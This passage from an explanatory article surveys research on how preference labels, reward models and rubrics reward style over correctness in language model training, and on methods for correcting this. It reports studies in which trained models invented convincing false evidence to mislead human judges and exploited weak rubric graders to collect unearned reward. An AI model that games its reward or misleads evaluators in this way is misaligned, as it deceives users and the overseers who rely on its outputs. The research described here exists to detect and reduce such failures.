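Test scores can discourage models from expressing doubt, as preference labels do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary tests favour guessing over admitting ignorance, because most of them give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

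If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1 - p)$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the expected score for answering is above zero only when the probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points, and 90% for 9 points.

A model taking a 100-question test might know 60 of the answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Ordinary scoring, which gives a point for each correct answer and no penalty for errors, awards it 60 points if it admits what it doesn't know and about 70 if it guesses, even though guessing produces about 30 wrong answers. If the test also deducts 3 points for each error, the model still gets 60 for admitting ignorance, but its expected score from guessing falls to 60 + 10 − 90, or −20.

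If raters miss most errors, comparing a guess with "I don't know" rewards guessing, much like a test with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose raters pick the guess unless they notice it is wrong. If the guess has a 25% chance of being right and raters notice 30% of errors, they will pick it 77.5% of the time.

Penalties for wrong answers work only if the grader has the right answer and the model can estimate its own chance of being right. The model also needs the size of the penalty, since a 60% chance of being right is enough for a quiz with small penalties but much too low for advice on a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test instructions to include the level of confidence required to answer.

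### Are users right to dislike hedges?

A developer could object that people dislike hedges because many are uninformative, and that penalising hedges therefore gives users what they want. OpenAI cut unnecessary caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant after user feedback, which is consistent with this view, and habitual hedging does make an answer longer without making it more useful.

The objection can justify choosing a plain right answer over a hedged one. But in most of the combinations that Fein and colleagues tested, the reward models chose a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one. The objection can't justify that choice, because a false answer harms a reader much more than a few unnecessary words do.

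Hedges can also be informative even when they are imperfect. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models from 2023 to indicate their confidence on multiple-choice questions, answers with strengthened wording were right 53% of the time and answers with weakened wording 32%. Suppose a user gains a point for relying on a right answer, loses a point for relying on a wrong one, and gets nothing for looking the answer up. Relying on the strengthened answers would earn 0.06 points per answer on average, and relying on the weakened ones would lose 0.36. The models sounded far too sure, but users would still have done better to look up the weakened answers than to rely on them.

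People can learn to use an AI's hedges when those hedges are accurate. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of a trivia game under this scoring system, with feedback after each round. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. By the later rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. The 97% figure is close to a best case, because the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants and no real model hedges this accurately.

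In another version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was perfectly calibrated afterwards. Participants made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds. When the AI had instead hedged five right answers, participants recovered to 98%. Only 25 people were recruited for each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that misplaced confidence does more lasting damage to trust than unnecessary caution.

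Participants took about 20 rounds, with feedback, to learn what the AI's wording meant. Raters usually see a few answers from models they can't identify and never find out which were true, so they can't tell an informative hedge from a habitual one. Developers could test whether this explains raters' dislike of hedging by showing one group a series of answers from a single model, with the correct answer after each, and another group the same answers without feedback. If the first group came to prefer hedges that had proved reliable, the dislike would be partly due to how developers collect labels.

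## What training on these rewards does to correctness

Many of the preferences in these datasets are mild, but training can amplify them. If a feature wins only 55% of otherwise even comparisons, a policy trained on them can end up using it almost every time, because training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers rather than towards matching the raters' proportions.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

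Suppose headings win 55% of otherwise even pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a heading is then worth 0.2 points of reward. Training also subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The policy that does best overall multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If headings are unrelated to everything else in the score, the odds of using one grow by a factor of

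$$e^{0.2/\beta}$$

Raters prefer headings only 55% of the time, but with β at 0.1, the factor is 7.4, so a model that put headings on half its answers would put them on 88%. With β at 0.05, it would put them on 98%.

The reward also rises with quality, so a policy can improve while it learns to favor style. To compare the two effects, suppose the reward is quality plus *b* times style, where quality covers everything raters ought to care about, including correctness. Quality and style are independent across answers, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy writes 16 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. On average, that reward is 1.766 standard deviations above the mean.

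With *b* = 0.5, the reward has a variance of 1 + 0.25, or a standard deviation of 1.118, so the winner's reward is 1.766 × 1.118 = 1.97 points above average. Quality contributes 1 of the 1.25 units of variance, and it gets the same share of the gain: 80%, or 1.58 points. The other 20% comes from style at half a point per unit, so style rises by 0.79. In general,

$$\text{quality gain} = \frac{1.766}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad \text{style gain} = \frac{1.766\,b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

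| Assumptions | Change in quality | Change in style |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ignores style (*b* = 0) | +1.77 | 0 |
| *b* = 0.5 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| *b* = 1 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| *b* = 0.5, style varies three times as much | +0.98 | +4.41 |
| *b* = 1, style varies three times as much and each unit costs half a point of quality | −1.22 | +4.41 |

In the first three rows, rewarding style weakens selection for quality, but quality still improves. The fourth row is probably closer to real training, because a model can double its bullet points more easily than its knowledge. When style varies more than quality, style accounts for most of the difference between high and low scores, so the developer mostly selects for style.

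In the last row, each unit of style lowers quality by half a point. Extra details might introduce errors, for instance, or a rigid layout might leave no room for a caveat. The reward gives a full point for each unit of style, so the net gain is half a point. The reward therefore rises by 3.18 points in both of the last two rows, and a developer who watched only the reward couldn't tell them apart.

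### Over-optimising a reward model

In this simple model, stronger selection moves quality further in the same direction. In real training, the direction can reverse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed this in an early and influential experiment. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised a policy against the smaller models, and used the large one to measure the answers' true quality.

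The large model's scores first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores went on rising. For best-of-N selection, the true gain followed a simple formula:

$$\text{gain} = d\,(u - v\,d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting policy, and *u* and *v* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when *d* reaches *u*/(2*v*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but over greater distances.

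Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise in the reward couldn't cause the fall, because true quality would then always rise with the score, as it does in the first four rows of the table. The relationship between score and quality must therefore change as optimisation goes on. For instance, three bullet points may make the rice answer easier to follow, while twenty may make the storage limit hard to find. A reward model trained only on comparisons between answers with a handful of bullets could keep raising the score for each one added.

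In this experiment, more comparisons helped once there were more than about 2,000. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model only made it stop earlier and did not improve its answers at a given distance from that model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with

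$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the distance the policy may move. They liken the problem to picking the largest of many draws from a bell curve using imperfect comparisons, which is close to the best-of-16 calculation. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula fitted the results very closely.

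If the formula holds, collecting more data helps only slowly. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means making log *M* four times as large, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. The formula also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop training early.

Both studies treat the large reward model's scores as ground truth, so they measure how far a learned reward departs from those scores and would miss any bias in the scores themselves. If the large model scored lists too highly, a policy that learned to write more lists would count as improved.

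### How little biased data is enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how biased the data must be before a reward model learns the bias. They removed from UltraFeedback all pairs containing the format they wanted to test, either lists or bold type. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format and the formatted one always won. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

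| Biased pairs added | Chose the list | Chose the bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% of the data | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. It may have had such a large effect on lists because no other pairs in the data concerned lists, so none contradicted the new ones. Ordinary preference data has lists in both winning and losing responses, so the same 100 pairs would probably matter less there.

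The researchers then used four of their reward models to train Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimisation. Llama already used a lot of lists and bold type, and all four reward models made it use more. This includes the one trained without biased pairs, which had shown almost no preference for or against lists on the test pairs. In Llama's ordinary answers, lists may have appeared alongside something else that this reward model rewarded.

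Training in rounds strengthened the habits further. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that had milder habits, had it write new answers in each round, and used the biased reward model to label them. One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as a single pass over all 60,000, and later rounds added more. No rater judged the new habits between rounds, so each set of new answers reinforced the fixed reward model's bias.

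Zhang and colleagues say the effect occurs because a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content, as in the fourth row of the best-of-16 table. They measured formatting during training but not factual accuracy, so their results are evidence that a policy picks up formatting habits quickly, but not that its answers become less correct.

### Copying a style without the knowledge

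A model can learn the style of a good answer without learning to give one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly ones users posted online. They used no preference labels or rewards. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

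The copies did no better than their starting models on tests of general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes they did worse. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the crowd workers rewarded confident, well-structured answers and missed the errors because few of them had the expertise or time to find them.

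If developers had used these ratings as preference labels, a wrong answer in ChatGPT's style would often have tied with a right one. A reward model trained on these labels could have learned what a good answer looks like but very little about whether it was correct.

The same study trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 factual questions like those in one of the tests. The model's accuracy on that test improved greatly and came close to ChatGPT's. The test counted only exact matches, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Even so, fine-tuning can improve accuracy when the examples cover the same kind of knowledge as the test.

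### Higher approval, same accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten for each program, without knowing whether the model had been through preference training.

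The reading models were trained against two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward used only the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests like these.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | Wrong answers people accepted, after |
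|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The reading models had learned to support wrong answers with specific details and explanations. They invented convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for a wrong choice, where the starting model had sometimes contradicted itself. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote for them.

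However, the experiment had serious faults. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined its code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story, so they could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, and according to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of these shortened texts lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

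They then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using the full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. To check whether the newer model alone explained this, they kept it but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the missing text. But unlike in their rerun of the original, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt also made some difference.

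The critique covers less than its title suggests. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's remaining errors. According to them, Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as a realistic feature of human evaluation, although their paper doesn't mention it. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

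The original human results are still informative because people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. They show what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the reward can only go to answers that sound right. Developers normally avoid giving a model a shortened story, but preference data contains many questions whose answers the rater doesn't know and doesn't look up, and for those questions the reward model is in much the same position.

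### Breaking the reward into a rubric

A rubric should make this kind of failure less likely, because a grader checks particular points instead of forming an overall impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways rubric grading can still go wrong. The grader may give credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even if the grader applies it correctly.

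The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An AI grader marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the rubric's total weight. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. To find the grader's mistakes, they had three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the same answers against the same rubrics.

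For each new version of the policy, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share of this new credit all three models rejected. With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader at a similar rate, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest policy.

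The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size, which a rubric for the rice question can illustrate:

- The answer meets only part of a criterion. The rubric asks for both the American and the British limit, and the grader gives credit for one.
- The grader fills in something the answer never states. The rubric asks why rice must cool quickly, and the grader gives credit for "cool it quickly".
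- The answer mentions something related but less exact. The rubric asks for the fact that spores survive cooking, and the grader accepts a general warning about bacteria.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The researchers also found a way to detect the problem without using the three frontier models. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking around the time the scores from the frontier models peaked, while the training reward kept rising until the end.

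### Following the rubric and losing quality

The strong grader didn't solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical policy trained with that grader to the starting model's answers, once with the rubrics and once without. Both comparisons produced a winner on 432 of the 500 questions. Of those 432, the frontier models chose the trained policy on 373 when they had the rubrics, but chose the starting model on 355 when they didn't.

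The table gives their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column comes from HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians.

| Quality rated | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
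| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The most likely cause is that the training rubrics give about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and under 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than every false or irrelevant thing it might add. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%, the largest rise of any category. A policy will learn to add disclaimers if its rubric gives points for them, even though raters may dislike hedges.

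The loss of correctness may be smaller than −0.85 suggests. The frontier models had instructions to count false claims and give a score of 5 for one or two errors and 3 for three or four. An answer with ten claims and one error would drop to around 3 if it grew to 30 claims with three errors, although the same share of its claims would be true. In the researchers' own analysis, answers that satisfied more of the criteria for including things tended to contain more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. After training, answers even met the criteria that directly check for incorrect statements slightly more often (39% against 36%). More errors can still do more harm, especially in medicine, but they don't necessarily mean that the model has become less knowledgeable.

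The physicians' rubrics also support a more favourable view. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the strong grader improved from 0.21 to 0.32 out of 1, while the one trained with the weak grader reached 0.29 and then fell to 0.28. The HealthBench rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults than the training rubrics do, although they too mostly reward inclusion. Whether the policy trained with the strong grader got better therefore depends on how much one values completeness over brevity, and no human compared the answers as a whole. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once and have not tested whether changing the rubrics' weights would prevent the decline. They add that the frontier models may share some of the graders' faults.

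### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, a commercial model tuned for human votes caused a public dispute. Meta's launch post for its Llama 4 models gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an experimental chat version of Maverick, one of those models. The score put that version second on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different version for download.

The arena's operators responded publicly that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and said that style and tone had been an important factor. When they added the downloadable version to the arena, it ranked around 32nd.

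The experimental version had still ranked fifth with style control. Either style control didn't adjust for much of what voters liked, or the two versions also differed in substance. The first explanation is plausible because style control covered length and formatting but not tone. Meta's launch post didn't explain how the experimental version was tuned, and the arena's votes don't show which version was more accurate. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but weak evidence about how such tuning affects correctness.

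### When style and accuracy improve together

Preference training often makes models more accurate, as it did in school mathematics for the small Llama model that Leng and colleagues trained. The best-of-16 calculation suggests that the size of the gain depends a good deal on how well the reward tracks correctness. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on style, the best of 16 answers gains 1.58 in correctness and 0.79 in style. If raters overlook most errors, the weight on correctness might fall to 0.2, and the gains would then be 0.66 in correctness and 1.64 in style. Correctness still improves, provided that the added style doesn't itself cause errors.

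Wen and colleagues tested the most favourable case by rewarding their models for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often than those from models trained on imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading arguments. The result also fits the corrected reading experiment, in which the reward model learned from ordinary votes but could check the answer against the story.

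The policy must also be able to find the right answer, as it could in the reading task once it had the whole story. Gudibande and colleagues' copies couldn't learn most of ChatGPT's knowledge from its conversations, however closely they matched its style. A reward can make right answers more common if the model already produces some, as it often does in mathematics. Otherwise, training can only favor some wrong answers over others, and it will tend to favor the best-presented ones.

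Even with a good check on the facts, the rest of the reward matters. Chen and colleagues had to reward relevance as well as supported claims to improve both accuracy and the judge's preference. On the rice question, a grader with both agencies' advice would reject the ten-day limit however professional the answer looked. It could then reward the heading and bullet points when they made the correct limit easier to find.

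## Ways to reward substance more than style

Style control corrects only a leaderboard. Developers can correct the training reward by changing the preference pairs, the reward model that learns from them, or the rubric if they use one.

### Pairs in which the fault always loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the data. Having measured how reward models treat length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, they built extra training pairs to discourage each of the five:

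1. They took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither answer had the fault.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer so that it had the fault.
3. The label stayed the same, so the chosen answer now beat a worse answer that also had, say, a lot of jargon.
4. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the models from drifting.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely moved. The average hides a split between the features:

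| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Before retraining, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did, so they had no general excess preference for structure to correct. Training on the new pairs made them penalize structure anyway. The models had also favored sycophantic answers less than people did, and retraining widened that gap. A developer might welcome this second change, since it counts as an error only because the study uses human preferences as its standard.

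The overshoot seems to follow from how the researchers built the pairs. In every new pair, the losing answer has the fault, so a reward model can do well on these pairs by scoring lists lower. To train it to ignore lists, a developer would also need pairs in which the better answer has the list.

RRM, a method that Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025, pairs an answer with one written for a different prompt and labels the answer that fits the prompt as better. Both may have headings and a confident tone, so neither feature predicts which answer is better, and nobody has to identify these features in advance. The method's weakness is that these pairs are easy to judge. If the question is how long rice keeps, a reward model can reject an answer about car tyres without knowing the correct answer.

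### RM-Bench

To find out whether a correction works, researchers need pairs in which style and correctness point in different directions. RM-Bench, a test from 2025, supplies them for chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a subtly wrong one, and each of these comes in three styles: short, longer in plain text, and longer with Markdown. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs, which fall into three settings:

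- In the easy setting, the right answer has more style than the wrong one.
- In the normal setting, the two have the same style.
- In the hard setting, the right answer has less style, as when the bare rice answer meets the false-number answer.

A reward model that always chose the more heavily styled answer would score 100% in the easy setting and 0% in the hard one, and a model that always chose the plainer answer would do the reverse. A high score in the hard setting can therefore come from judging content well or from a bias toward plainer answers, and the easy-setting score is needed to tell which.

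### Taking length out of the score

ODIN (2024), an early correction inside the reward model, gives that model two outputs on top of one shared network. Training pushes one output to follow the length of the answer and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer then discards the length output before training the policy. This method corrects only for length and requires training a new reward model.

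Later methods correct an existing reward model as it scores. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compare their method, CIRM, which handles five features, with two that handle only length. The simpler of those two subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other uses regression to estimate how much of the score is associated with length, and subtracts that amount.

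CIRM adjusts individual neurons in the reward model. The researchers took 500 examples from RewardBench and counted characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold passages and words repeated from the prompt. They then found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each count. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM holds those neurons at their median values, so their activity no longer varies with features such as the answer's length or amount of bold text.

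The example question is why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is long, has bold text and mentions a nonexistent "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. The unedited reward model, FsfairX, scored the false answer very slightly higher (−3.03 against −3.05). With CIRM, the correct answer scored higher (−3.06 against −3.13).

The example flatters the method. Over the whole of RM-Bench, CIRM hardly changed this reward model:

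| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression overshot. The reward model's accuracy rose by 30 points in the hard setting but fell by almost as much in the easy setting, leaving its overall accuracy unchanged. The hard setting alone would therefore give a misleading impression of great success. Before the regression, the model was 39 points more accurate when the right answer was the more stylish one than when it was the less stylish one. Afterward, it was 20 points less accurate.

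CIRM avoided that trade-off in FsfairX mostly because it did very little. Shinoda and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the number of neurons, which came to about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million. In a smaller reward model, it came to about 21,000 of 1.2 million, and the hard score rose from 45.7% to 47.6% while the easy score fell by half a point.

None of the corrections moved the normal score by more than two points in either reward model. This is expected, because the two answers in those pairs have the same style, so removing the influence of style doesn't help a reward model pick the right one. For example, the full rice answer and the false-number answer differ only in one number, and no correction for style can teach a reward model which number is right.

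### BiasReducer's edit to the final step

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The edit that stopped reward models from penalising hedges is similar, but it targets one bias chosen by the developer. BiasReducer starts with seven biases (length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy) and selects which to correct for each new set of answers.

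The method first learns how the reward model represents each feature. For about 54,000 Skywork pairs, it takes the difference between the model's internal numbers for the two answers and trains a small network to rebuild that difference from a few components, reserving one for each feature. To tie a component to length, for example, it uses natural differences in word count along with answers that a language model has lengthened or shortened. A spare component captures the changes common to all rewrites, whichever feature they target.

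The method then works out a correction for each feature. It finds the direction **c** in which the internal numbers move as the feature increases, and changes the final weights **w** to

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}$$

Suppose there are only two internal numbers, with weights (2, 1), and length affects only the first. With λ = 0.5 the weights become (1, 1), so length counts half as much. With λ = 1 they become (0, 1), so length stops counting. With λ = 1.5 they become (−1, 1), so the reward model penalises length. BiasReducer tries twelve values of λ up to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on about 13,000 held-out Skywork pairs by more than two percentage points.

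Finally, the method chooses which corrections to apply for a new set of answers, without using data on which answers people preferred. It ranks the seven features twice, once by how closely the scores follow each feature and once by how much correcting for it would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and applies up to four corrections, starting with the top-ranked feature.

The table shows average accuracy over five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison method trains the models further with an approach like RRM's.

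| Test | Before | RRM-style training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard setting | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven superficial biases | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

Safety questions raise the RM-Bench average considerably, because the reward models scored 85% on them before the edit and 90% after. Scores rose from 26% to 45% in chat, from 32% to 44% in code and from 41% to 48% in mathematics. These gains are large, but in all three areas the edited models still preferred the stylish wrong answer more than half the time. On JudgeBiasBench, the RRM-style training did better than BiasReducer for two of the five reward models.

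The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the hardest to interpret because a reward model could score 100% by always picking the shorter answer. Liu and colleagues built the test from 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. For one of the five reward models, BiasReducer set λ to 1.5 for length on this test, which reverses the model's length preference instead of just removing it. Its corrections to the same model on RM-Bench were all partial.

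The two-point limit on any drop in the score on ordinary pairs guards against overcorrection, and it does constrain the method. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a single correction at full strength would have raised the hard score by 22.8 points, but BiasReducer used a weaker one that raised it by 9.2, apparently because the full correction lowered the score on ordinary pairs too much. However, another reward model supplied most of the original labels in the collection those pairs come from. Scores for the easy and normal settings would be a better check, but the results cover only the hard one.

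The researchers also trained two small policies against one of the reward models, with and without the edit, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade their answers to 100 prompts. The share of needlessly wordy answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 53% to 74% with the original reward, but only to 58% with the edited one. The share of sycophantic answers rose from 6% to 8% with the original reward and fell to 4% with the edited one. Quality, out of 10, was 4.29 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. For the other policy, a small Llama, quality was nearly the same with both (4.02 and 4.01). The edit therefore made answers shorter and less flattering, with little sign that it made them more correct.

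### Additive and all-or-nothing scoring

Training on rubrics can produce long answers that meet more criteria but are worse overall, even though rubrics were meant to make style matter less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to the way most rubrics add up their points.

Suppose someone writes that they have crushing chest pain, and a 9-point rubric has two groups of criteria. The urgent group gives 3 points for saying to call 911, 1 for saying not to drive and 1 for saying to unlock the front door. The background group gives 1 point each for common causes, risk factors, a follow-up visit and diet. Under grouped scoring, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group.

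| Answer | Additive score | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent advice only | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Everything except the call to 911 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Everything except unlocking the door | 8/9 = 0.89 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Additive scoring ranks the answer that leaves out the ambulance above the short one that mentions it, because points for diet tips offset the omission. Grouping reverses that order, but it gives the last two answers the same score, although one omits advice that could save the person's life and the other omits a detail about a door. Requiring every criterion on the list would be worse still, since all three answers would score zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

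Grouping also changes how much reward a policy gets for each piece of advice. Under additive scoring, advising the user to call 911 always adds 3/9, or 0.33. Under grouped scoring it adds 5/9, but only if the answer also meets the other two urgent criteria. If the policy meets each of those independently 95% of the time, the advice adds 0.50 on average. If it meets each only half the time, the advice adds 0.14. Grouping therefore gives a nearly competent policy a strong incentive to complete the group, but gives a weak one less reward for the crucial advice than additive scoring would.

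The study's method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. The model then rewrites each group as a single description ending in a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group. The clause is meant to catch faults that no criterion mentions. In one answer from a policy trained with additive scoring, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. The answer can still get credit on a checklist for including the instruction, but a clause against delaying urgent care can remove that credit.

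The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with both kinds of reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded coverage, which is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training.

| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive rubric | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

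When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the additively trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. The ProRubric policy used about 5,300 and met both.

Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Grouping the original criteria word for word, with no failure clauses, recovered about a third of the loss. This is decent evidence that addition is part of the problem, though it leaves most of the loss unexplained. ProRubric ended 17 points below the untrained model. Plain fine-tuning on example answers, with no reward, finished above the untrained model on appropriateness and matched ProRubric's coverage. However, it lowered the score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric hardly changed that score. A developer with good example answers might reasonably start with fine-tuning.

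A cheap test in the same study shows how much incentive remains. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in each reward:

| Edit | Additive | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

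A harmless paraphrase moved each reward by about 1 point, so changes that small mean little. If the effects add up, an answer that replaces the key advice with a mention of a specific item would gain 6.4 points under the additive reward and neither gain nor lose points under ProRubric. ProRubric's result is much better, but a reward for medical advice should presumably penalize that swap.

### Charging for what an answer didn't need

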